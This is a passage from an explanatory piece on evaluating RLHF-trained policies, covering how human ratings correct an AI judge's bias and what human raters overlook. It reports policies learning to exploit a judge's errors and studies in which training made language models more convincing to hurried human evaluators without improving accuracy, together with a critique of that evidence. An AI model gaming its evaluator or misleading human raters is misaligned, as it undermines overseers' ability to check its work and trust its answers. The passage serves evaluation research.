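The human sample removes the judge's average error, however large. The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the raters agree on individual pairs, and the basic formula can be less precise than the human ratings alone. A refined version multiplies the AI verdicts in both terms by a weight. The developer estimates this weight from the data so that a poor judge counts for less. The table shows how many ordinary human ratings the 400 would be equivalent to in this example.

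| Agreement between the judge and the raters | Basic formula | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 330 | 470 |
| 80% | 490 | 610 |
| 90% | 950 | 1,060 |

High agreement between a judge and human raters is hard to reach on open-ended tasks because raters also disagree with one another. In one set of comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time, and the study's larger reward model agreed with a rater 70.8% of the time. If a judge agrees with raters only that often, the method saves few ratings.

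The human ratings must cover the trained policy's own answers, because training changes the judge's error. Suppose the judge overstated the starting policy's win rate by only 1 point, and the policy then learned to exploit the judge's error. A developer who reused the old ratings would subtract 1 point instead of 7 and report a win rate of 61% instead of 55%. That 6-point difference is the exploitation the evaluation was supposed to find. Each new policy therefore needs a new random sample of pairs for people to rate. If people rate only the pairs on which several AI judges disagree, the correction won't apply to the other pairs.

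The result is an estimate of how the raters would have judged the large set, so it includes their preference for length. Applying the method to pairs matched for length avoids that problem, but the raters' other errors remain.

### What raters overlook

Matching answers for length doesn't stop an assertive tone from influencing raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. This is a particular risk after a length correction, because the stronger penalty in the length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* left the policy more confident and less accurate. Even when answers are equally long, raters may favor such a policy's answers because they sound confident, without noticing the errors.

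*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Wen and colleagues found that training made the policies better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

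Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They examined the code and found that the policy received only the beginning of each text. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of these shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. Training could therefore teach the policy to sound convincing, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

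When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they used the newer model with the original shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model, or another of their changes, must therefore explain part of the difference. They still consider the general risk plausible.

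For a debiasing evaluation, why a policy is misleading matters less than whether raters can detect it. The critique casts doubt on how often normal training produces misleading policies, but it doesn't show that hurried raters would detect one. A debiased policy may also have learned from a judge that could not check the policy's claims, which Chandna and colleagues blame for the original result.

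Raters do better with more time, access to the source material and, for technical questions, relevant expertise. The developer should also ask about factual errors separately from overall preference, so that a pleasant tone has less influence on the count. The developer can measure how many errors raters miss by inserting known mistakes into some of each policy's answers. Suppose raters catch 60% of the inserted mistakes in the uncorrected policy's answers but only 40% in the debiased policy's more confident ones. If they then report 12 errors per 100 answers for both policies, the actual error rates are about 20 and 30 per 100.
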